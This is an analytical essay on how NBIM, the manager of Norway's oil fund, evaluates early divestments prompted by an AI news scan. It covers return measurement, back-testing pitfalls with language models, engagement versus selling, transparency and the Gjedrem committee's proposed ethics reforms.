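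The evaluation must also count every sale, because the shares of small companies often fall sharply for reasons unrelated to why NBIM sold them. If NBIM sold its shares in 20 companies on worthless information, their returns relative to the market might average zero over the next year, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 45 percentage points. If those returns followed a bell curve, about 19 percent of the companies, or nearly four of the 20, would lag the market by 40 points or more. NBIM could then truthfully report "multiple instances" of avoided losses, although about as many of the companies would have beaten the market by 40 points or more.

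### The returns NBIM reports

Norges Bank Investment Management does count the failures when it measures its risk-based divestments as a whole. It compares the return on its equity reference portfolio with what the return would have been without any of these divestments. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Effect during the year | +0.05 | −0.04 |
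| Cumulative effect since 2012 | +0.64 | +0.68 |
| Climate change (part of the cumulative effect) | +0.30 | +0.36 |
| Human rights (part of the cumulative effect) | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Average effect per year since 2012 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

NBIM values the cumulative gain at 12 billion kroner.

The cumulative gain rose from 0.64 to 0.68 points in 2025 even though the sales lost money that year, probably because of compounding. European Pensions' *NBIM posts 15.1 per cent return in 2025* reports that the fund's shares returned 19.3 percent. The earlier lead of 0.64 points would have grown with them to about 0.76 before the year's loss reduced it. Compounding also explains why the average gain is 0.01 points a year when 0.68 divided by 14 years is nearly 0.05. A hundred dollars invested in shares in 2012 would have grown to several hundred by 2025, including 68 cents from the divestments.

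By the same reasoning, the human rights sales must have lost money relative to the market in 2025, since their cumulative gain shrank while the market rose. The gain from the climate sales grew about as fast as the market, so those sales made little difference that year. The fund sold most of the companies in the human rights group long before the AI scan existed, so the poor result is not evidence against the scan.

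The 0.04 points lost in 2025 come to about 6 billion kroner on a share portfolio of roughly 15,000 billion kroner. That is half as much as the gain that remains from 14 years of divestments. The companies NBIM had sold by the end of 2024 would have made up about 0.4 percent of its shares, so they must have beaten the rest of the portfolio by roughly 9 percentage points in 2025 for their absence to lower the return by that much. In 2024 they had lagged by more than 10 points. With swings this large, a single year's result is very little evidence of whether NBIM is good at choosing what to sell.

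After the 2024 results, Carine Smith Ihenacho, NBIM's chief governance and compliance officer, defended the divestments by saying "we make money", Net Zero Investor reported. The divestments did make money over the whole period, though not in every year. NBIM says it accepts temporary underperformance if it believes the risk behind a sale will not materialise in the short term.

This is a fair answer for a coal company whose main problem is a carbon tax ten years away. It is much less convincing for an early sale, which NBIM makes because it expects other investors to react soon. Without a deadline, NBIM could also call the loss from any sale temporary. It could avoid this by writing down, on the day of each sale, when it expects the risk to affect the price.

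As another comparison, ethical exclusions of companies for their conduct have raised the benchmark's cumulative return by about 1.10 percentage points since 2006, with exclusions for severe environmental damage contributing most. Excluding companies for their products, mainly weapons, has lowered it by 3.51 points. The conduct exclusions were slow and public, so the fund evidently gained from avoiding some badly behaved companies without being faster than other investors.

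### Two successful cases

NBIM reports the financial effect of two individual decisions. In 2024 it declined to buy shares in a small producer of agricultural commodities that had just entered the benchmark. It had found signs of false accounts, tax evasion and money laundering, along with too much debt and unpaid bills to suppliers. The shares did worse than the market in 2025, and NBIM gained 52 million kroner relative to the benchmark by not owning them.

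The second company was a steel producer with repeated safety and environmental failures, including an incident that injured dozens of workers. NBIM decided to sell in 2018. The share kept pace with the market for the first few years and then did slightly better, so anyone evaluating the sale at that point would have judged it a mistake. Later the share fell behind, and by 2025 the cumulative gain from selling was 115 million kroner.

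Both decisions came before the first-day scan. The steel case supports patience, but it doesn't show whether speed matters, since the price took years to fall. In the other case, NBIM does not say why the share price fell. The suspected fraud may have come to light, or investors may have noticed the debt.

The two gains add up to 167 million kroner, or 1.4 percent of the 12 billion. NBIM picked these two examples from more than 600 decisions and did not describe a sale that lost money.

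### How quickly prices react to bad news

An early sale helps only if the price falls afterwards. People who trade the share may already know a story that is obscure in Oslo. The food producer's shares trade in India, where many investors read Tamil. The newspaper published its article eight months before the fund bought shares, and the price could have fallen the week the article came out.

Most news about companies' conduct hardly moves prices. In *Which Corporate ESG News Does the Market React To?*, Serafeim and Yoon (2022) studied 3,109 companies and found that prices reacted only to news on issues that a standards board had listed as financially material for the company's industry. In an earlier draft, they reported that prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent when more than five articles carried such bad news on the same day. Most of the reaction came that day. On a $7.5 million holding,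 a 0.7 percent fall is $52,500, which is less than the assumed cost of selling. But the average includes many minor stories, and a serious one could cause a much larger fall.

Misconduct may also cost shareholders more over several years than on any single day. *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), by the finance researcher Simon Glossner, describes a study based on more than 80,000 RepRisk reports about listed US companies. A portfolio of companies with many past incidents lagged the market by about 3.5 percent a year, and a similar European portfolio by 2.5 percent. Analysts had expected higher profits from these companies, and investors seemed surprised when more incidents followed. The effect was stronger at companies that attract little attention or are hard to value.

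Those results support NBIM's focus on obscure companies more than its focus on speed. RepRisk had already recorded the incidents, so an investor could have avoided the losses by using a vendor's data. Glossner also measured companies' records over time, whereas a first-day flag may rest on one article. He could not rule out that some other weakness caused both the incidents and the poor returns.

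Language models let researchers measure slow price reactions to news over days instead of years. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 US companies were good or bad for the share price. Companies with bad overnight news opened 1.79 percent lower on average. Betting against them at the opening price then earned 0.26 percent a day before costs, compared with 0.08 percent for buying shares in companies with good news. The price movement after the opening was more than five times as strong for the smallest companies as for the rest.

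This is the best evidence that investors react slowly to bad news about small companies, but the average gain is modest. Costs of 0.2 percent per round trip (one purchase and one sale) wiped out the profit from the full strategy, which traded daily. NBIM would sell only once, but selling a small emerging-market share could cost several times that much. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, also fell as more people used such models, from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. If other investors start running similar scans, NBIM's head start will probably shrink too.

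Investors are not always slower to react to bad news than to good. *ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (2025) used *Wall Street Journal* articles to predict the US market as a whole and found that investors were slow to react to good news. But the *Journal* is one of the best-known news sources, so this is weak evidence of how investors react to news in a Tamil regional paper.

Share prices seem to adjust to news more slowly when assessments of a company differ. Serafeim (2020) reported that share prices responded less to ESG news when rating firms disagreed about the company. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, had six language models judge the same headlines. When the models' judgments of a small company differed, its share price drifted more in the weeks after an earnings announcement. Prices may therefore adjust most slowly for the companies that are hardest to judge with AI. NBIM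 could run several models on each flag and have people look more closely at those where the results differ.

For large companies, the chance to trade on public news may be gone within hours. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, gave AI models news about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, 15 minutes before the market opened. They measured how well each model's ranking of the shares matched the price moves, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Three commercial models scored 0.074 to 0.077 for the move from the previous close to the opening price, and about zero for the rest of the day. By the time an investor could trade at the open, the price already reflected the information the models had drawn from the news.

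NBIM's claim is about small companies in emerging markets, which have fewer analysts and less trading than large companies. None of these studies looked at local-language reports of misconduct at such companies, so they don't directly test the claim.

In 2024 Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) examined how share prices moved when the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate goals, withdrew its recognition of a company's target. Prices fell significantly in developed markets. In emerging markets they fell less, and NBIM could not distinguish the fall from chance. If investors in emerging markets care as little about labour abuse, NBIM could be the first to find a true report of it and still avoid no loss by selling. Those investors may instead react slowly, which NBIM would have missed because it followed prices for only five trading days after each event.

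Prices can also fall too far. Dehkordi and colleagues cite their earlier work on about 3,000 US companies, which found that investors react too little to numbers and too much to stories. An exposé of forced labour is a story, so the company's share price might later recover part of its fall. A one-week measurement would then exaggerate the loss the fund had avoided.

### Why testing on old news can mislead

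NBIM could back-test its scan by giving a model newspaper articles from 2021, recording which companies the model flags and checking how their shares did afterwards. The results would probably overstate how well the scan works, because a model trained on text up to 2026 may have been trained on reports of a fraud that became public in 2023. It could flag the company because of those later reports, even if the 2021 article was not especially alarming.

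The simplest solution is to use only news published after the model's training data ends. Lopez-Lira and Tang did this with a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021. But recent models leave only a short period to test. According to *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), that period is too short for reliable conclusions, while long back-tests are systematically misleading.

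Hiding the company's name helps only partly, because models can often still identify the company. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, people, dates and price moves from the news, then asked the models to pick the right company from four in the same sector. The commercial models chose correctly in 62 to 74 percent of cases, against 28 percent for a comparison method. A model has probably seen less text about a small Indian food producer than about a member of the S&P 500, but it could still recognize the smaller company from an unusual scandal.

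Researchers have also tried to separate memory from understanding. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* proposes prompting the model to recall what happened and then subtracting the influence of that memory from its answer. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained models only on text from before the test period. Across 61,290 observations from 2014 to 2024, these models' judgements of headlines still predicted the next day's returns. Some of the predictive power therefore comes from reading the news, so a good back-test result is not necessarily due to memory alone.

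Search engines can also return information that wasn't available at the time being tested. A search today for a company that has since collapsed will rank the famous exposé above the local article that preceded it, and news sites often update old pages without changing the date. Dehkordi and colleagues recorded when each piece of information became available and left out running stories that websites had updated in place. To back-test NBIM's scan, researchers would need scandals that broke after the model's training ended and archived copies of local articles.

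Even in a careful test, good early results may not last. Dehkordi and colleagues also trained their own model, which scored 0.055 and 0.065 in two separate quarters of 2025. They fixed their analysis plan before looking at the results for January to July 2026, when the score fell to 0.020, too low to distinguish from chance. None of the trading strategies they specified in advance held up after costs and a correction for the number of variants they tried. NBIM's early sales come from less than a year of scanning, and NBIM chose what to report after seeing the results.

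### How much one sale can save

The fund's average stake is 1.5 percent, which in a company worth $500 million comes to $7.5 million. If the shares fall 40 percent relative to the market after the fund sells, it saves $3 million, or about 0.00014 percent of its $2.2 trillion. NBIM would need about 73 such sales in a year to raise the fund's return by 0.01 percentage points.

Savings of that size are too small to detect in the fund's overall results. In 2025 the fund trailed its benchmark by 0.28 percentage points, or about $6 billion on $2.2 trillion, which is roughly 2,000 times the saving from one sale.

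Three million dollars would still pay for a lot of searching and checking. Mistakenly selling this stake and buying it back would cost about $150,000 if the share kept pace with the market, so avoiding one fall of 40 percent would cover the cost of 20 such mistakes.

NBIM could still lose money if it sold on every flag. Suppose it sold 100 flagged companies without review and only 15 of the flags were right, the rate calculated earlier for a scan of the whole portfolio. If those 15 shares each fell 40 percent against the market, the fund would gain about $31 million after the cost of the 85 mistaken sales. If they fell only 10 percent on average, it would lose about $2.6 million. A quick review that removed most of the false alarms would make the sales worthwhile in both cases, as long as it finished before the price fell.

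### How many sales would be enough

Suppose the shares NBIM sells early lag the market by an average of 10 percentage points over the following year, with a standard deviation of 45 points. The uncertainty in that average, called the standard error, is 45 divided by the square root of the number of sales. Researchers usually treat an effect as more than chance only if it is about two standard errors or more from zero. With 81 sales, the standard error is 45/9, or 5 points, so an average lag of 10 points just meets that standard.

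| Average lag behind the market | Independent sales needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 324 |
| 10% | 81 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 40% | 6 |

If every early sale avoided a loss of about 40 percent, a handful of sales would be enough to show the benefit. But it is unlikely that every sale did, because some flags are wrong and some true stories never affect the share price.

The numbers in the table are also minimums. With 81 sales and a true lag of 10 percent, the measured average would fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance. NBIM would need about 160 sales for a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect, and more still if the sales were not independent. Food companies in India sold in the same month, for example, would be affected by the same stock market and harvest. If sales came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between the returns in each group, the number needed to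 reach two standard errors would rise from 81 to 146.

NBIM decided to sell or avoid 58 companies in 2025 for all reasons. If the first-day scan led to 15 sales a year, it would take more than five years to reach 81 sales. By then NBIM would have replaced the model several times, so the result would reflect scanning in general more than any one version of the tool.

Judging the fund as a whole takes even longer. NBIM reports that the fund has beaten its benchmark by 0.24 percentage points a year since it began. An evaluation published by the Norwegian government puts the fund's information ratio at 0.41 after costs (the ratio is the average excess return divided by its volatility). At that ratio, it takes about 24 years of results for the average excess return to be two standard errors above zero. The evaluation covers 27 years, but the scan began in 2025.

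### Records that would test the claim

NBIM can use dates and prices to establish whether each sale was early, without waiting for 81 sales, even while the average saving remains uncertain.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Time of the flag, with a saved copy of each source | Fixes what the model found and when |
| Date of the first local report | Shows how long local investors had to react |
| Dates of the first international report and first vendor alert | Show how far ahead NBIM was |
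| Sale date, price and trading costs | Show what NBIM received |
| Later returns on the share, the fund's other shares and similar companies | Show whether the sale saved money and whether the company's own problems explain it |

If the food producer's share price fell mostly between the Tamil article and NBIM's sale, local investors were faster than NBIM. If it fell soon after an international newspaper picked up the story, and NBIM had already sold, the claim would hold for that company. If it never fell, the sale avoided no loss, even if the article was accurate.

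The list should include the flags that reviewers rejected and the companies that NBIM flagged but kept. If the companies whose flags were rejected later did as badly as the ones NBIM sold, the reviewers were dismissing good flags. If the companies it flagged but kept did well, the reviewers may have chosen wisely, but NBIM may also have kept them because their problems were milder. Since most of these holdings are small, NBIM could get a cleaner comparison by deciding at random, in borderline cases, whether to sell at once or wait three months.

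NBIM should choose the measurement periods and the groups of similar companies before it sees any returns. Otherwise it could choose whichever period made a sale look best. Three months would suit a claim that NBIM sold before the market reacted to the news, and three years would allow time for the slower risks that it says it is willing to wait for.

NBIM could keep the names of the companies it sells secret and still allow outside checks by publishing a cryptographic hash of its list every quarter. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Dehkordi and colleagues used one to prove that they had not altered their plan after seeing the results. Traders could learn nothing about the companies from the code, but an auditor could later use it to confirm that NBIM had not removed any failures from the list.

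NBIM must already have its sale dates and prices, and the daily AI assessments are presumably dated. The date of the first local report will often be the hardest to establish later, unless the scan saves a copy of each article on the day it flags the risk.

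## What early selling means for the people harmed and for public scrutiny

An early sale protects the fund from a fall in the share price but does not by itself help the workers. Suppose Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) confirms that the invented Indian food producer has not paid its canning workers for four months, and sells its shares in the company within a week. The company still owes the workers 18 million rupees, and its managers may not notice that the fund has sold.

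An early sale also mostly moves a loss from one investor to another, which is a normal part of share trading. If the share price falls by 40 percent after the sale, the investor who bought the fund's shares bears the loss that NBIM avoided.

### Whether a quiet sale puts pressure on the company

Selling can help workers if it makes abuse expensive for the people who control the company. The food producer is worth 20 billion rupees, and its founding family owns more than half. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost the family over a billion rupees, more than 50 times the unpaid wages. If investors reliably sold when they learned of unpaid wages, the family would have a strong reason to pay the workers.

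Selling early puts pressure on the family only if the share price falls and the family knows why. But NBIM does best when the price holds up until it has finished selling, and it doesn't publicly explain the sale afterwards. A quiet sale of 1.5 percent of the shares therefore creates very little pressure. If many investors ran similar scans, prices would probably fall sooner after a local report and the pressure would be greater.

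NBIM acknowledges part of this problem. On its web page *What is a risk-based divestment?*, NBIM calls selling a last resort and accepts that a sale will not necessarily change how a company behaves. It says this is why it always tries first to influence the company through dialogue and voting.

This is hard to reconcile with the early sales. NBIM sold those companies soon after buying them and before the wider market reacted, which may have left no time for a serious dialogue. Or NBIM may have decided that talking to such small companies was not worth trying. If so, "always" describes how it treats large holdings better than how it treats the small ones where the scan is most useful.

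### The case for putting returns first

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) responds that Norway gave it a financial job. In its annual report, chief governance and compliance officer Carine Smith Ihenacho writes that its one mission is to generate long-term financial returns. She argues that sound governance and sustainable business practices are essential for lasting value, so avoiding companies that mistreat their workers serves that mission. She adds that NBIM is a minority shareholder and should be honest about what it can achieve.

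A democratic argument also supports this position. Parliament and the finance ministry decide which investments are morally unacceptable, and nobody elected NBIM's portfolio managers. If the managers sold companies because of their own moral views, they would be deciding which wrongs Norway refuses to profit from. The government also wants to keep politicians at a distance from individual investments. The finance ministry's white paper, *Statens pensjonsfond 2026* (Finansdepartementet, 2026), combines this principle with a call for as much openness as sound management allows.

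The fund's size has made the financial argument more pressing. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, an article for the public broadcaster NRK, Tollersrud (2026) describes the welfare state as wholly dependent on the fund's returns and asks whether Norway can still afford high ethical standards. Past exclusions for misconduct, at least, give little reason to worry about the cost, since they have raised the benchmark's return.

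A more serious weakness of the financial test is that harm counts only when it costs shareholders money. NBIM lists risk-based divestment among its responses to the most severe harm it finds in due diligence, but such divestment does little for the victims of an abuse too small to affect a large company's value.

### Whether staying works better

Critics of quick selling assume that a shareholder who stays can influence the company. NBIM has tested this for climate policy. It found that, of 59 companies it had urged to adopt net zero targets, 17 percent, or about ten, had set science-based ones, compared with 2 to 16 percent across groups of similar or high-emitting companies.

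NBIM concludes, fairly but cautiously, that its dialogues can play a role. The difference from the closest comparison group is less than one company. NBIM also chose which companies to approach, and some may have been planning a target anyway. Announcing a climate target is very different from paying overdue wages, and large emitters have more reason to listen to a global fund than a family-controlled food producer does.

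Dialogue can also take many years. In 2013 the finance ministry asked Norges Bank to raise oil spills in the Niger Delta with the oil companies Shell and Eni for five to ten years, and the bank later extended this by two years. The dialogue with Shell lasted twelve years, and the bank ended it after the company sold its onshore business in Nigeria in March 2025. That sale passed the oilfields to a new owner, much as the fund passes on its shares when it sells them.

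Waiting a few months to sell a small holding need not cost the fund much. Its 1.5 percent stake in the food producer would be worth 300 million rupees. The expected loss from a possible American import ban was calculated earlier as 3 percent, so keeping the shares would cost the fund about 9 million rupees on average, or half of what the company owes its workers. Staff time is probably the bigger obstacle. NBIM held 66 risk-based dialogues in 2025, so even a few dozen more with tiny companies would be a large increase.

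NBIM could also sell first and write to the company afterwards. If it wrote first, the company's answer might contain inside information, which would block the sale. In the letter, NBIM could explain what it had found and what it would need to see before buying the shares again.

Such a letter might influence a company, because NBIM sometimes reverses its divestments. It reversed 16 in 2024, according to Net Zero Investor's *Circumstances can change*, and 14 in 2025. Those two years account for 30 of the 39 reversals since 2012. A company that doesn't know why NBIM sold, or even that it sold, can't deliberately work towards a reversal.

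If NBIM wrote to the company, managers might try to find out which workers spoke to the newspaper, so the letter would have to leave out details that could identify them. NBIM would also have less influence after selling its shares, although the difference would be small because it held only 1.5 percent of a family-controlled company.

### What the UN and OECD standards require

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies both deal with the choice between staying invested in a company and selling. The fund's mandate refers to both of these international standards.

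*Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"* (Grova, 2026) explains what the UN principles mean for the fund. The Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions (LO) commissioned the report, and John Eirik Grova used to work for the secretariat of the UN mandate that promotes the principles, so he supports them. But two people who were centrally involved in developing the principles reviewed his draft, which makes his account of the principles' content more reliable.

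On his reading, an investor should proceed roughly as follows:

1. Look for harm across the whole portfolio and deal with the most severe cases first.
2. Accept responsibility for responding, however small the stake and even if the investor only follows an index. A small stake limits what the investor can do, but not its duty to try.
3. Use its influence to get the company to stop the harm, if necessary together with other investors.
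4. Escalate if that fails, and consider selling if the company shows no willingness to improve and the harm is severe enough.

The UN's own commentary on the principles adds that a business should consider whether ending the relationship would itself harm people.

The first-day scan suits the first step because it can reveal abuse at small companies that few investors look at, and forced labour is among the most severe harms a company can cause. The early sales are harder to reconcile with the third step. If NBIM sold without contacting the company or other shareholders, it skipped the stage where an investor should use its influence. Even if a 1.5 percent stake gives NBIM no influence alone, ten investors with stakes that size would hold 15 percent of the food producer. The family could still outvote them but would find them harder to ignore.

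The standards don't always favour staying invested, either. Grova argues that dialogue is less effective and less credible when a company knows the investor cannot sell. He also reports that in March 2026 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights criticised Norway's suspension of new exclusions. In the group's view, removing the option to divest when companies breach international norms is inconsistent with the UN principles.

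NBIM can still sell for financial reasons, so the criticism applies mainly to severe abuses that have little effect on a company's value.

Norway's ethical guidelines did not directly follow the UN and OECD standards. The Council on Ethics explains that the criteria and threshold for exclusion were meant to be independent. That may change, since finance minister Jens Stoltenberg has told LO that the new framework will be based on those standards from 2027.

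### What the company and the public find out

The openness of a decision depends on which route the fund takes out of a company.

| | Ethical exclusion, until November 2025 | Council's risk assessment, since November 2025 | Risk-based divestment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Serious breach of ethical norms | Serious breach of ethical norms | Risk to the company's long-term value |
| Company's name | Published | Not published | Not published |
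| Reasons | Published for each company | Not published | Criteria and yearly totals by topic |
| Company's chance to respond | Early in the process and, in conduct cases, on a draft | The council still contacts companies | Not disclosed |

The council had to tell a company which matters could lead to exclusion and give it an early chance to present its views. For the public, the Norwegian government's *Observation and exclusion of companies* names companies under headings such as corruption and human rights abuses, and lists the recommendations published in 2025 with the criterion and decision in each case.

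*Hvor ansvarlig er Oljefondet*, a report from ForUM, a network of Norwegian campaign groups, points out that the council's advice became public even when Norges Bank rejected it, so people could see when the bank had done so. Between 2015 and 2025, the bank put seven companies under observation after the council had recommended excluding them.

Publication gave the decisions influence beyond the fund. Grova writes that investors in other countries used the council's recommendations as a reference. One of the best-known recommendations led to Walmart's exclusion in 2006 for systematic abuses of human and labour rights. A foreign pension fund could read the reasons and decide whether to sell its own Walmart shares or question the company's managers. If NBIM sells its shares in the food producer without announcing it, other investors don't learn about the canning plant.

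In 2025 Norges Bank announced that it was excluding ten companies, while NBIM decided to sell or avoid 58 without naming any of them. NBIM's explanation of risk-based divestment does not mention telling a company that it has been sold or giving it a chance to correct a mistake.

NBIM's public list of holdings is of limited help because NBIM updates it only twice a year. A company that it buys in February and sells in March may never appear. If NBIM bought a company on a random day and sold it ten days later, there would be about a one in 18 chance that it owned the shares on one of the two reporting dates. Early sales are therefore the hardest for outsiders to detect. Even when a company disappears from the list, the reason may be an ordinary investment decision or a change in the index.

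Secrecy protects companies that are flagged by mistake. A quiet sale of a small stake does them almost no damage, whereas a public accusation of forced labour could drive away customers and lenders, so it makes sense that companies had a right to respond before a public exclusion. To name the companies it sells, NBIM would need much stronger evidence and would have to hear their side first, which would take longer than an early sale allows.

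The argument for secrecy weakens with time. NBIM still has not named the steel producer it decided to sell in 2018, although it has published its reasons for selling and the company left the benchmark index in 2025. Other traders can hardly exploit a sale that old.

"Our transparency extends our impact beyond our ownership stake," Ihenacho writes. She says others take notice when NBIM publishes its votes and explains its reasoning. This is a good argument for openness, and NBIM should publish its reasons for selling too.

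Named companies also seem to return to the fund more often than companies NBIM divests from. Between 2015 and 2025, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice and lifted 20 exclusions. NBIM has reversed about 6 percent of its divestments. This is weak evidence that publicity makes companies improve, because the two groups differ and some of the 20 were probably excluded before 2015. The council also reviewed every excluded company each year, which alone may explain the gap.

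### The suspension of November 2025

NBIM's freedom to sell without the council's advice had caused a dispute before parliament suspended new exclusions. In the summer of 2025 the fund drew heavy criticism for its investments in Israeli companies linked to the war in Gaza, and it sold several of them.

The Supervisory Council (Norges Banks representantskap) had been reviewing the bank's work in a related area when it asked why nobody had told it how much freedom the bank apparently had to make such sales. The bank answered that its changes after 1 August 2025 were within the existing rules, but conceded that it could have communicated more clearly.

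If the supervisors did not understand the scope of risk-based divestment, the public is unlikely to have understood it either. The Supervisory Council has continued to ask about these sales. Minutes from Norges Banks representantskap (2026) show that its members discussed the reasons for risk-based divestments on 26 February 2026, the day NBIM announced its AI screening. Such supervisors could examine the early sales in confidence, which would provide some scrutiny without revealing company names to traders.

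Israel was not the only reason for the suspension. Grova also describes a concern that the council might recommend excluding large technology companies, which make up so much of the index that the fund could no longer follow it closely without them. That concern hardly applies to small companies like the food producer, whose absence would barely affect the fund's return, but the suspension covers companies of every size.

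The temporary guidelines keep the old ethical criteria but change what happens when a company meets them. The Council on Ethics' work plan, *Virksomhetsplan for 2026* (Etikkrådet, 2026), quotes their stated purpose, which is to identify companies for possible active ownership by Norges Bank. The council investigates much as before and intends to apply the same threshold it used for recommending exclusion. It then sends the bank a confidential risk assessment, and the bank decides how to follow up.

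The council still publishes its recommendations to lift old exclusions when a company's conduct has become acceptable, but the public can't learn when the council has found another company's conduct unacceptable.

NBIM can share its early findings with the council. Before the suspension, a flag on the canning plant could have led to a factory inspection, a published recommendation and a public exclusion. An inspection can still take place, but its findings now go into a confidential document.

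An early sale may also end the council's interest in a company, because the council monitors companies that the fund has invested in. If NBIM sells the food producer in its first week, the council may never open a case. NBIM could prevent this by passing every serious flag to the council, including those on companies it has already sold.

Cecilie Hellestveit, a former member of the council, told the newspaper Klassekampen that the suspension had weakened Norway's power to drive ethical investment (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*). Grova reports that former chairs of the council and academic experts have warned of weaker independent assessments, more politics and less transparency.

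### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, chaired the nine-member committee that reviewed the framework. The committee's October 2026 report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), described two ethical obligations. The first is to contribute to the welfare of present and future generations, and the second is to avoid companies that pose an unacceptable risk of serious ethical breaches.

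The committee would let the bank choose which measure to use, but the bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. NHH reports that the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them would remain public.

The promise of openness would be valuable if the bank excluded the food producer. But the way Norway measures NBIM's results gives NBIM a reason to prefer a quiet sale. Selling the shares before they fall improves NBIM's relative return, while NBIM gets no credit if the bank excludes the company. A quiet sale is also faster. NBIM may well ignore this incentive, but the incentive would matter less if a rule required serious flags to go to the council whether or not NBIM had sold.

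The emphasis on influence could help workers if NBIM extended it to small companies. It could also hurt them if formal dialogue took years while NBIM sold the same kind of company within days whenever it saw a financial risk. The workers' chances of getting help from the fund would then depend on whether their mistreatment threatened the share price.

Critics object to the weight the committee gives to returns. Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, an article on the climate news site Energi og Klima, that the proposals would let economic considerations override ethical ones. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance told the site that this would weaken the fund's climate requirements in practice. The same objection could apply to forced labour, where stopping the abuse may also cost the company money.

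Much of the political reaction concerned a separate proposal to allow investment in some makers of nuclear weapons. But Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party, also said pausing the council's work was a mistake. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party disagreed, saying the fund exists to secure the welfare of future generations and should not be an instrument of foreign policy. The Conservatives called the report a good starting point, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026).

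Prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government will make its own proposal after the consultation. His Labour Party governs without a majority and needs the Socialist Left and the Greens to pass its budget. Both parties have attacked parts of the report, so the final rules may differ from what the committee recommended.
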